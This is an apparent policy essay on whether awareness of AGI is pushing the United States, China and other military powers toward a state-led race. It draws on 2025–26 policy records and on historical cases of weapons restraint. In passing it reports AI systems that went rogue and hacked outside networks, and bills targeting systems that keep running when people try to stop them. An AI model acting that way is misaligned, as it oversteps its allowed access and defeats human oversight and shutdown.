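The next defence act could still change this. Congress sets defence policy in an annual authorisation act and provides the money in a separate appropriations bill. By mid-October 2026, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the 2027 authorisation (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The appropriations bill was further behind. A draft dated 15 November, six weeks into the fiscal year it was meant to fund, was still awaiting review by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026).

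### Trump's first year: permits and private money

Trump revoked Biden's AI safety order on his first day back in office in January 2025. The next day he joined the heads of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank to announce Stargate, a plan to invest up to $500 billion in American data centres over four years. The companies and their investors were to provide the money, and Trump offered to use emergency powers to help them get electricity.

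Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 contained more than 90 measures, including faster permits for data centres and chip factories, fewer regulations and wider use of AI in the Pentagon. Its main title was *Winning the Race*, but it set no target for reaching AGI. A month later David Sacks, his AI adviser, wrote that forecasts of a rapid take-off to AGI had turned out to be wrong, because no leading model was pulling away from the others.

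Sacks's view complicates the argument that awareness of AGI causes governments to accelerate. He wanted the United States to win an AI race but rejected Bostrom and Aschenbrenner's reason for racing. A government may clear obstacles for AI companies because it wants economic growth, exports or better weapons, so the Action Plan does not show that the administration believed AGI would be decisive.

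#### The Genesis Mission

Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025, calling for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". He directed the Department of Energy, which runs the national laboratories, to connect their supercomputers and scientific data, train AI models for science, and build agents to test hypotheses and automate parts of research.

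The Genesis Mission involves the government in AI development, but its purpose is to speed up work on problems such as fusion and new materials. AGI is not among its stated goals. Better tools for automating research might help someone build AGI, but a model trained to predict how a plasma behaves is far from one that can do nearly all cognitive work.

The initial budget was also small. In December 2025 the department announced a little over $320 million for AI in science under the mission. The Manhattan Project took 0.4% of gross domestic product in 1944, which would be about $120 billion a year in a $30 trillion economy. The announced sum is less than 0.3% of that $120 billion, so even ten such rounds a year would not make Genesis a crash programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

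### NSPM-11 and its deadlines

In June 2026 Trump signed two documents on frontier AI within four days. The first, an executive order of 2 June, set up a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before their release. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the system as apparently a response to the models' cybersecurity risks. The order did not speed up the companies developing these models.

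The second document was the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced Biden's memorandum. In it, Trump promised "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries". Most of the memorandum is about getting commercial AI to soldiers and intelligence officers faster. It never mentions AGI or superintelligence, though Trump's phrase sounds like Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage.

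Trump gave the agencies two sets of deadlines, including these:

- **By 3 September 2026 (90 days):** a roadmap for access to advanced computing, an updated directive on autonomous weapons and a classified annex.
- **By 3 October 2026 (120 days):** faster procurement of the most advanced models from several suppliers, partnerships with willing companies to protect their technology, and the first steps towards a reserve of outside AI specialists.

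It is unclear whether the agencies met the computing and procurement deadlines. Trump did not require them to publish the roadmap, so they could have finished it without announcing it.

The 90-day deadline also applied only to the roadmap, which was to cover a test range and new high-security computing facilities for "next-generation AI systems operating at scale". Trump set no date for opening them and made the work depend on money from Congress. The facilities could one day host a state AGI project, but they could equally well run commercial models on secret data, which is what the rest of the memorandum is about.

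The procurement clause aims to close "the capability gap" between the AI available to the public and the AI available to national security staff. In 2026 the government was trying to catch up with products that anyone could buy, unlike in 1945, when it had an atomic bomb that the public did not know existed.

Writing for CFR, Nguyen draws a similar conclusion. He calls NSPM-11 "neither deregulation nor acceleration" and sees it as a way to manage the government's dependence on companies whose work it cannot match. The memorandum offers those companies contracts and help with security. In return, they must not be able to switch off or substantially alter a system in military use without the government's approval. The Pentagon's legal dispute with Anthropic shaped this requirement. Nguyen's reading is more persuasive about AI development than about adoption, since Trump explicitly ordered the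 agencies to adopt AI faster.

Military adoption sped up further in the autumn. On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth created Project Agincourt to prepare a new command for drones and other autonomous systems by October 2027. The office in charge will coordinate investment and devise a quicker way to buy such systems, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The Senate committee's version of the defence act would authorise a similar command. By 2 December the project's leaders had issued an internal memo with near-term deadlines (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

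Hegseth's project to field drones and autonomous vehicles has an organisation, a timetable and probable support in Congress, none of which a federal AGI project has.

### Selling chips to the rival

For much of its first two years, the administration made it easier to export advanced chips, including to China. In May 2025 it withdrew a Biden rule that would have limited chip sales across most of the world. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, it agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. If the administration had believed that AGI would soon decide the balance of power, it would have had a strong reason to keep advanced chips from China.

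By May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to records released by the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). They included 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, which the Pentagon now lists as Chinese military companies. But Nvidia and AMD had not delivered any of these chips by May, and Nvidia says it has since stopped sending H200s to China.

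Some officials argued that selling the H200 to Chinese companies would keep them dependent on American technology. The chip was also a generation behind Nvidia's best, which remained off limits. Both points help explain the policy, but they make more sense if the United States is competing for customers than if it is in a race where a lead of a few months could be decisive.

The policy began to tighten again in November 2026. The immediate cause was a spy scandal, not fear of AGI. In the uproar that followed, the Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in overseas data centres. Leaders of both parties in the House supported adding chip restrictions to the 2027 defence act, and one bill under discussion would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China.

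### Companies ask for a slower pace

By the autumn of 2026, some of the companies that the government was expected to speed up were asking for limits. AI systems had gone rogue and hacked into outside networks, and researchers at the laboratories publicly warned that the technology could kill people on a vast scale. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside the laboratories, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI said he agreed.

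Trump refused to slow AI development. On 26 September he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and three days later he vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press. He argued that a slowdown could give Chinese firms an advantage, AFP reported in ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026).

Trump's refusal to limit the pace of AI is the clearest evidence in the American record for the motive premise, because he gave fear of a rival as his reason. Amodei was asking for a limit on every company, since a company that slows down by itself risks being overtaken by a competitor. AGI will probably arrive sooner than it would have under such a limit, but the refusal didn't change the pace the companies were already keeping.

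#### The accord

On 29 September Trump and six technology leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that Trump described as "self-policing". According to Crowell & Moring, it calls for controls on models during training and use, a team inside each company to check them, and outside audits. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vice President JD Vance used the occasion to praise working with AI companies rather than regulating them.

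The accord is voluntary, and its deadlines are modest. Officials met the signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) on 3 December to set those deadlines. The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year, and to aim for a review by an independent board committee by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The accord might slow some releases slightly if the companies keep to it. It does not commit the government to any spending on development.

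Trump also signed an order on 29 September that told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* explains that, in the order, the new term covers everything in the existing legal definition of AI, including software that makes predictions or recommendations. A search of federal documents for "super intelligence" will therefore find far more results in 2027 than in 2025, even if officials' beliefs about AGI have not changed.

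#### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with three officials from the Pentagon, the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office. Its task is to coordinate federal policy so that the country "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", Trump wrote in a post quoted in Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

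Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* quotes Clayton's explanation of the motive to the *Wall Street Journal*: "The risk of not being first is high." Putting an intelligence chief in charge also suggests the White House sees AI partly as a contest between states. But Clayton did not say what he meant by "first," and the administration uses "super intelligence" for all AI, so his remark may not refer to AGI.

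The Super Intelligence Force's known duties are advisory. According to the *Journal*'s account of its charter, it will review AI risks and the current systems for reporting breaches and hacks, then recommend ways to improve the federal response under existing powers. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what role the government should play, so its report is due about 1 February 2027. Trump had said he would model it on the Space Force, a branch of the armed forces with its own budget and personnel, but it is a committee of officials who have other jobs.

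In November the Justice Department announced its own task force to coordinate prosecutions and protect American AI from misuse by foreign states and criminals, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. The task force has no role in building AI.

### The new Congress

The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and AI was a large part of the campaign. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres.

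Most of the prominent bills on frontier AI waiting for the new Congress would restrain development:

- **The FRONTIER Act**, which has sponsors from both parties, would require audits and incident reports. The commerce secretary could suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.
- **The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act**, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency existed to protect the public.
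- **The AI Kill Switch Act**, which Representative Ted Lieu plans to push, would require companies to be able to shut their systems down.

The Sanders bill defines superintelligence partly by whether a system can speed up AI research, break into secured systems and keep running when people try to stop it. A system could meet those tests while being much worse than the best humans at most other tasks, so the ban might apply earlier than the word "superintelligence" suggests.

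Few of these bills are likely to become law quickly. Eleven AI bills cleared a House committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached a floor vote by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, short of the 290 and 67 they would need to override a veto alone. Congress may also make building easier. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would change federal permitting and protect households from the electricity costs of data centres.

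RAND's war games suggested that how officials respond to powerful AI depends on which event brings it to their attention, and the autumn of 2026 fits that pattern. The news was about systems that escaped control, and lawmakers proposed audits and shutdown powers. If proof of a Chinese crash programme had emerged in those months instead, the Commission's 2024 recommendation might have found more supporters.

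### How Aschenbrenner's forecast is doing

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the United States would have "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. He expected the mood in Washington to turn sombre first, around 2026 or 2027, as AI's abilities became impossible to ignore. He thought it absurd that a government would let a start-up develop superintelligence by itself.

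| What Aschenbrenner expected | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Alarm in Washington around 2026–27 | Clear in Congress, weaker in the White House |
| Government help in securing the laboratories | Ordered in NSPM-11, for willing companies only |
| Laboratories that merge, or join the state in a joint venture | No sign; the companies still compete |
| A vast computing cluster for the project | Companies build their own; the government has ordered a roadmap |
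| Leading researchers at a secure government site | No sign |

He was right that AI would become central to national politics within a few years, but less accurate about what would follow. The president has treated AI as a commercial and military contest that companies can win for him, while many in Congress want tighter control of those companies. Neither side has made a serious attempt to take over AI development.

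Most of the forecast's window is still to come, so it has not failed. The lack of a project so far is only weak evidence against it. Suppose, for illustration, that in 2024 someone gave the forecast a 50% chance of being correct. They put the chance of seeing a funded forerunner by the end of 2026 at 40% if the forecast was correct and 10% if it was wrong. Having seen none, they should lower their estimate to 40%.

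The history of the atomic bomb is also a reason to be cautious about rejecting the forecast, since the US government took more than three years to commit fully to building it. Four years have passed since ChatGPT's release, but only two since the Commission's recommendation.

However, a defender could claim success too easily, because "some form" of project might be read to include the accord, Genesis or a large Pentagon contract. A fair test would require the government to fund or direct the development of a frontier system with AGI as its stated aim. A secret project could meet this test without outsiders knowing, and NSPM-11 does have a classified annex. But a project on the scale Aschenbrenner described would be hard to hide, as Katzke and Futerman argued.

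Two reports will give an early indication of whether the government plans to speed up AGI development. The Pentagon's steering committee must send Congress its assessment of AGI by 31 January 2027, and Clayton's recommendations on the government's role are due the next day. A request for money to build a frontier system would put events back on the schedule Aschenbrenner forecast. If the reports propose better incident reporting instead, less than two years would remain for his forecast to come true.

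## Have China and other military powers responded in the same way?

If a strong defence sector and an awareness of AGI were enough to start a race, several countries should be racing by now. China matters most, because Americans who argue for racing nearly always name it as the opponent. But Russia, Israel, the United Kingdom, France, India and South Korea also have long experience with military technology and access to the same forecasts.

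In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) say that a state races to AGI if its actions on frontier AI are "primarily driven" by the goal of reaching AGI before others. They add that a race needs a clear finish, so there is no race for gross domestic product. By this standard, a state that wants more AI in its factories every year is competing but not racing to AGI.

### From AlphaGo to the 2017 plan

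In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, an ancient Chinese board game. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, the Chinese player then ranked first in the world. Two months later the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The investor Kai-Fu Lee called AlphaGo's victories China's "Sputnik moment", and many accounts repeat the comparison.

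The matches probably helped draw attention to AI, but other events did too. The Chinese government had already issued a three-year AI plan in May 2016, and the Obama administration published two reports on AI that October, which gave Chinese planners a model to follow and a rival to compete with. The victory over Ke Jie almost certainly came too late to prompt the plan, since several ministries had to draft it.

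China's 2017 plan was mostly about industry and science. Garrison Lovely points out in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* that it set a target of 1 trillion yuan for the size of the AI industry in 2030, which suggests normal industrial growth rather than a technology that would transform the economy. China has since passed that target, years early and without AGI. In December 2026 the industry ministry put the core AI industry above 1.2 trillion yuan ($179 billion), according to 24 Chasa's *Основният сектор на индустрията за изкуствен интелект в Китай*.

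The plan also included AI in military-civil fusion, the policy of sharing technology, staff and equipment between civilian industry and the armed forces. Xi Jinping had made this a national strategy in 2015, and in January 2017 he took charge of a new commission to run it. Military-civil fusion is China's closest equivalent to a defence-oriented technology strategy, so if such strategies lead to AGI races, China should be an early case.

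Observers disagree about how far the policy reaches into the AI companies. Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology, writes in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that the companies building China's most advanced models are all civilian, with few or no links to the military. The Pentagon disagrees about at least two of them, Alibaba and Tencent. Both could be partly right, since a company can sell services to an army that has no say in its research goals. The army's own interest seems to be in adopting AI. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, says that the army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries.

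### After DeepSeek

In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese company that grew out of a hedge fund, released R1, a model that came close to OpenAI's best at the time. The leadership responded quickly, and in February Xi met entrepreneurs including DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. In April he held a study session on AI for the Politburo, the Party's top two dozen officials. The same month he visited a centre for AI start-ups in Shanghai and told developers that AI was "a cause for young people", according to the state media report *AI push moves innovation into everyday life* (ECNS, 2026). But he did not take over DeepSeek or order a crash programme.

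The main policy that followed was AI Plus, which the State Council issued in August 2025. It aims to have AI agents and smart devices in more than 70% of their intended uses by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. China could meet these adoption targets with AI well short of AGI.

AGI did appear in the next major document, the 15th Five-Year Plan, which was published in March 2026 and sets policy until 2030. One clause calls for the country to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", as translated in *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, a forum post. The post criticizes the plan for giving AGI less than half a sentence in 140 pages. A commenter replies that five-year plans usually affect the promotion of provincial leaders, so even a short clause commits more resources than the 2017 plan did.

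| Date | Text or meeting | What it says about AGI | Main emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | State Council's AI plan | A passing reference to theories of "general AI" | World-leading industry and research by 2030 |
| October 2018 | Politburo study session | Nothing by name | Original breakthroughs, control of core technology |
| April 2023 | Politburo meeting | A brief mention | The economy |
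| April 2025 | Politburo study session | Nothing by name | Self-reliance in chips and software, wide use |
| August 2025 | AI Plus | Nothing by name | Adoption across the economy |
| March 2026 | 15th Five-Year Plan | "Explore" paths towards it | Chips, computing power, productivity |

Concordia AI, a safety organisation based in Beijing, argues in *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) that the wording is deliberately cautious, since "exploring" implies neither a date nor confidence in any one method. The surrounding measures are more concrete. CNA's *China's new five-year plan calls for AI throughout its economy, tech breakthroughs* reports that they include very large computing clusters with cheap electricity and support for open-source AI. Business Standard's *Beyond AI* reports that China wants research spending to grow by at least 7% a year, but that money also has to fund quantum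 computing, nuclear fusion and much else.

### A term with two meanings

Much of the dispute about China's aims depends on the meaning of the phrase *tongyong rengong zhineng*. It can mean "artificial general intelligence", but also "general-purpose AI", a much weaker idea that covers any system with many uses, including ChatGPT.

ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* accepts the weaker meaning for the 2017 plan but not for the 2026 plan, because the newer plan lists general-purpose large models separately. This inference is reasonable, and the verb "explore" also supports it, since a government has no need to explore paths to something its companies already sell.

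In other documents the weaker meaning fits better. In December 2023 Inner Mongolia and Anhui each hosted a competition for applications of the technology, and more than 120 companies entered the one in Inner Mongolia. AGI did not exist then, so the companies could hardly have been applying it. The frequency of the phrase is therefore a poor measure of Beijing's interest in AGI, much as "super intelligence" has become a poor search term for American policy.

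### The case that Beijing is racing

*AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, published in October 2025 by the Jamestown Foundation, an American research organisation, begins with local government support for AGI. In 2020 the city of Beijing and the science ministry backed a new institute, BIGAI, to build "general intelligent agents" with the core abilities of the human mind. Its founder, Song-Chun Zhu, had returned from the University of California, Los Angeles. In 2023 the city promised to pool computing power, fund research on large models and look for new routes to AGI. Shanghai announced its own programme in April 2025.

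The article then argues that the central government has adopted the same goal and that AI Plus serves it. Wide use of AI brings in money and political support that help sustain frontier research, and the research produces better systems to use. On this view, Beijing's enthusiasm for applications doesn't mean it lacks interest in AGI.

The local evidence strongly supports at least the belief premise. Officials in Beijing thought AGI plausible enough to found an institute for it two years before ChatGPT. The evidence about the central government is weaker. In June 2025 the industry ministry told its units to plan for general-purpose and industry-specific large models, and the article concludes that AGI had become part of national industrial strategy. But the ministry could want large models in factories without expecting AGI.

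The article quotes Xi telling the Politburo in April 2025 to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage", a translation that makes him sound more like Bostrom than he did in Chinese. It later translates the same words as "gaining the upper hand and securing an advantage". This milder version is closer to the original, because the Chinese phrase refers to moving early and contains no word for "decisive".

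The argument that adoption supports research is harder to answer, because American companies also pay for frontier research partly with revenue from products. But if adoption counts as evidence of a race, so would almost any AI policy, and the claim that China is racing becomes very hard to test.

China's route to AGI might also differ from the American one. *Wuhan's AI Development*, a Georgetown University report by Hannas, Chang and Chou, finds that top state-funded institutes are trying to reach AGI by putting AI into real environments, where it learns by acting. They are using the city of Wuhan as the test bed. Observers who look only for giant data centres could miss this work, though the most capable systems in both countries have so far come from large models.

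### The case that Beijing wants AI in use

Most writers who doubt that China is racing to AGI accept that it wants to lead in AI, but they disagree about what kind of lead it wants. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) contrasts Beijing's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, describes officials who want AI to be widely used at home in ways they can monitor and steer. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, in a newsletter reproduced by Personal Learnings, notes that Xi's 2025 remarks to the Politburo did not mention AGI and that the AI Plus initiative does not refer to it directly.

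Lovely criticised the US-China Commission, which had just called for an American AGI programme. One of its members, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI". Lovely searched the Commission's 793-page report for evidence and found only a handful of references to AGI, all in passages recommending an American race. He also found basic errors, such as a description of OpenAI as a "model". He argued that the Commission had proposed a huge programme without showing that the US had a competitor in a race to AGI, though he did not claim to know that China wasn't racing.

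In his reply, Gwern cited the physicist Steve Hsu, who had long predicted that China would overtake the West in science and had recently met researchers, officials and investors there. By Gwern's account, Hsu found no interest in an AI arms race. Chinese scientists preferred safe, easily cited work to bold research, and nobody would spend a billion dollars on one training run without clear support from top leadership. They were also confident that China could copy any American breakthrough within a few years and sell it more cheaply.

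Gwern concluded that the United States might easily be the first to build AGI, but only because no other country was racing to do so. He argued that once AGI existed, China would know it was possible and would have every reason to build its own within a year or two. The United States would then lose its lead unless it was willing to use that time to stop China by force or sabotage.

This is second-hand evidence from one traveller, and Gwern's summary leaves out part of what Hsu said. *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's fast follower* quotes Hsu mentioning national plans to build data centres and produce chips, and confidence that China would not fall "way behind in the race for AGI or ASI" (artificial superintelligence). China therefore seems to intend to stay close. The evidence also dates from 2024, before DeepSeek's success gave China a reason to aim higher.

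### What the money, chips and models suggest

China's spending is better evidence of its response than the words it uses. In January 2025 it set up a national AI investment fund of 60 billion yuan, about $8 billion. The four largest American cloud companies have announced about $650 billion of AI spending for 2026, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. China's effort also includes local government subsidies for computing power, a much larger fund for chip-making, and Alibaba's promise of 380 billion yuan over three years. Even so, no published Chinese budget resembles a crash programme for AGI.

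A shortage of chips could explain China's priorities just as well as a lack of interest in AGI could. American export controls keep the best chips out of China, and a country that cannot build the largest training clusters has good reason to focus on efficiency and applications, whatever it thinks about AGI.

Beijing's policy on the chips it *can* buy helps distinguish between the two explanations. In 2025 regulators reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying certain Nvidia chips made for the Chinese market, which benefited Chinese chipmakers. A government that expected AGI within a year or two would probably have wanted every chip available, especially if it feared that Washington would later cut off the supply. The decision makes most sense if Chinese leaders expect a contest lasting decades.

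China's approach to open-source AI also suggests that it isn't seeking a decisive strategic advantage. Chinese companies give away some of their best models for anyone to copy, and Xi has made this part of his diplomacy. In July 2026 he said that AI development "should not be a solo performance by a single country", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). A state that sought such an advantage would keep these models to itself. But China gives up little by releasing them while it is behind, so the policy might end if a Chinese company took the lead.

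There are signs that Beijing's approach could change. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* cites a July 2026 Reuters report that Chinese regulators were considering limits on overseas access to the country's most advanced models. If they adopt them, it will be harder to argue that Beijing sees frontier AI as an ordinary product.

### What Chinese companies and experts say

Some Chinese company leaders talk about AGI much as their American counterparts do. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was a certainty and that the ultimate goal was superintelligence. Brookings treats him and Liang as exceptions in an industry more interested in efficiency, adoption and robots than in AGI. An executive at MiniMax, another model developer, told ECNS that AI would become like "water, electricity or coal".

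The exceptions have become more common. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that by November 2026 the developer Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist had called self-improving AI "a very plain idea". His impression is that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but not superintelligence. If so, they expect very capable machines but not an intelligence explosion.

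The state has begun to discuss that possibility too. The same month, *Qiushi*, the Party's theoretical journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with people's and threaten human survival. The article is some of the best evidence that the idea has reached people close to power, but it treats the idea as a danger and does not propose that China get there first or slow down.

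Doubts about a race do not mean that China favours a pause. According to 72news.ru's *Китайские эксперты отвергли призывы Запада замедлить развитие ИИ* (2026), Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee for AI strategy, rejected Western calls to slow down in December 2026 and said that development was the main thing. Gong Ke, who heads a state-backed institute on AI strategy, wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace. A government following Gong's advice would let its companies continue, roughly as Trump has done.

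Most plausibly, Beijing wants to stay near the frontier, funds some research aimed at AGI, and puts most of its effort into using AI. That is not yet a race to AGI by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's definition, though the case for calling it one was stronger in late 2026 than in 2024.

### Six other military powers

The remaining countries differ greatly in size, and their governments define AI spending differently. The figures below are commitments announced by the dates shown, and later budgets may have raised them.

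| Country | Defence-technology record | Stated view of AGI | Money and computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Nuclear weapons, missiles, submarines | "Strong" AI named as a research problem in the 2019 strategy | Modest state programmes; sanctions limit access to chips |
| Israel | Missile defence, drones, cyber-intelligence | Not a prominent state goal | State grant of 160 million shekels (about $45 million) towards a national supercomputer (2025) |
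| United Kingdom | Radar, nuclear submarines, signals intelligence | Long-term risk taken "seriously" in the 2021 strategy | Plan to expand public AI computing twentyfold by 2030 (2025) |
| France | Nuclear weapons, fighter aircraft | Not a prominent state goal; stress on independence | €109 billion, mostly private (2025); military AI agency with about €300 million a year |
| India | Nuclear weapons, missiles | Not a prominent state goal; stress on applications | About $1.25 billion over five years (2024) |
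| South Korea | Artillery, tanks, memory chips | Science ministry has proposed AGI research | About 10 trillion won ($7 billion) for AI in the 2026 budget |

Russia is the clearest example of a country whose leader declared AI strategically important but did little to speed up AGI development. In September 2017, Vladimir Putin told students that whoever led in AI would rule the world. Russia had no company near the frontier, though people have quoted the remark ever since as proof of an arms race. After it invaded Ukraine in 2022, Russia also lost many of its software engineers and its legal access to advanced chips. Its army has focused on putting AI into drones rather than on developing AGI.

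Israel has perhaps the closest ties between army and technology industry of any country in the table. Veterans of its signals-intelligence unit have founded many of its best-known companies. Israel was also quick to adopt AI in war, and used it to select targets in Gaza. None of this led the government to seek AGI. Systems that do one job well can satisfy a strong military demand for AI.

Britain fits the claim least well. Its government wrote about the risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" in its national AI strategy in September 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, and more plainly than any other country had at that stage. It also had excellent intelligence services, and DeepMind, though owned by Google, was in London. Yet its best-known response was to found an institute in 2023 to test AI models for dangers, and it left development to companies.

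France and South Korea have both spent more on AI because they fear dependence on foreign suppliers. South Korea comes closest to pursuing AGI explicitly. In 2025 its science ministry proposed an AGI research programme worth about 1 trillion won ($700 million). But South Korea's policy mainly aims to make the country one of the top three AI powers, behind the United States and China, which suggests that its government doesn't think only first place counts.

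### Belief, motive or means?

Most of the six lack the means to race. India's five-year AI budget is less than the four American cloud companies plan to spend in a day. These states' inaction is therefore weak evidence against the claim, which does not imply that a country would start a race it could not afford. Britain and Israel can expect to buy or borrow American systems instead, which is consistent with Horowitz's theory.

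The choices of other military powers count more heavily against the stronger version of the claim, that a defence-oriented technology strategy leads a state to move first. The states that have written most openly about AGI are Britain, which worried about safety, and South Korea, which wants to protect its industry. Russia and Israel, where military needs shape technology policy more strongly, have mostly sought better weapons.

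China has much more of what a race would need, including engineers, electricity and money, and mainly lacks the best chips. Its leaders plainly believe that AI matters to national power, but they seem to lack the belief that AGI is close and that arriving second would be disastrous. Concern about keeping control may also weaken the Party's motive to race. In September 2026 the head of state security, Chen Yixin, warned that AI could threaten the Party's hold on power, according to The News International's *China’s spy chief reveals growing fears over AI’s impact* (2026).

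Only the United States and China can test whether awareness leads to a race, and they are not independent cases because each watches the other. If Hsu was right that Chinese officials expect to catch up after any American breakthrough, they will stay calm only while no American lead looks permanent. An openly funded American AGI project could persuade them that such a lead was coming. Lovely compared the talk of a Chinese race with the missile gap. Washington could check that gap by counting missiles in satellite images, but it cannot learn from such images whether a Chinese data centre is training a system meant to become AGI or one meant to run a port.

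## Could learning of AGI's importance lead governments to restraint instead?

A government that learns how AGI could increase national power may also learn about its dangers. Its engineers might lose control of the system, or a frightened rival might attack before they finished it. Leaders who took these dangers as seriously as the benefits might prefer that nobody build AGI for now. The premise that they would want to speed up its development would then be false. States have given up powerful weapons before, sometimes after studying them for years.

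### Two weapons that governments gave up

President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons on 25 November 1969. The United States had worked on them since the Second World War, and its trials over the Pacific in the 1960s suggested that a few aircraft could infect people across a very large area. Nixon gave them up without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. He had several reasons:

- Commanders had little use for them. Diseases take days to act, depend on the weather and can spread back to the side that released them. Nuclear weapons already deterred a biological attack.
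- American research could show poorer states how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson pressed this argument on Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser.
- Public opinion had turned. Critics of the Vietnam War objected to tear gas and herbicides, and in 1968 thousands of sheep died near an Army test site in Utah after a trial of nerve gas.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, banned the development, production and stockpiling of such weapons. Meselson's argument could also apply to AGI. If rivals can steal or copy American systems, an American crash programme might arm them.

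Sweden began research on atomic weapons in 1945, and in 1954 the commander of its armed forces called publicly for a Swedish bomb. The country had uranium, a reactor programme and capable engineers, but support for the bomb faded. It competed for money with aircraft and other conventional weapons. Officers came to doubt that a few small bombs would stop a Soviet invasion, and some feared that they would make Sweden a nuclear target. The governing Social Democrats were divided, and the party's women's federation was strongly opposed. Swedish leaders also expected American help in a war, although the country was officially neutral. The government put off the decision for years and signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968.

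In both countries, officials liked the weapon less the more they studied it. But both could do without it because American nuclear weapons already protected them. A state whose rival gained a decisive strategic advantage would have no such protection, because an advantage that large would also defeat the state's nuclear deterrent.

### The Soviet programme and Greenwood's finding

The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian maker of drugs and vaccines, and the whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Moscow did not admit the truth until 1992.

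The Biological Weapons Convention provided for no routine inspections, and they would have been difficult anyway, because a plant that grows anthrax looks much like one that makes vaccines. Former Soviet scientists also said their superiors had never believed the Americans had stopped. Nixon's decision to end the American program therefore failed to reassure the Soviet government, the one that mattered most. A pause in AGI development would face the same problems of verification and distrust.

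Nuclear treaties were easier to verify, since satellites could count missile silos and submarines. Even so, Greenwood found that no nuclear arms agreement had stopped a technology that the United States both wanted and could build. The 1972 agreements fit this finding. One capped the number of missile launchers but did not restrict multiple warheads, which the United States had begun to deploy two years earlier. The other, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, restricted missile defences, but many American officials doubted that these would work against a large attack. The United States left the treaty in 2002, when it wanted a defence against smaller nuclear powers.

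The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles looks like an exception because it led the United States to destroy more than 800 missiles, including some of its newest. But the country kept very similar cruise missiles on ships and submarines.

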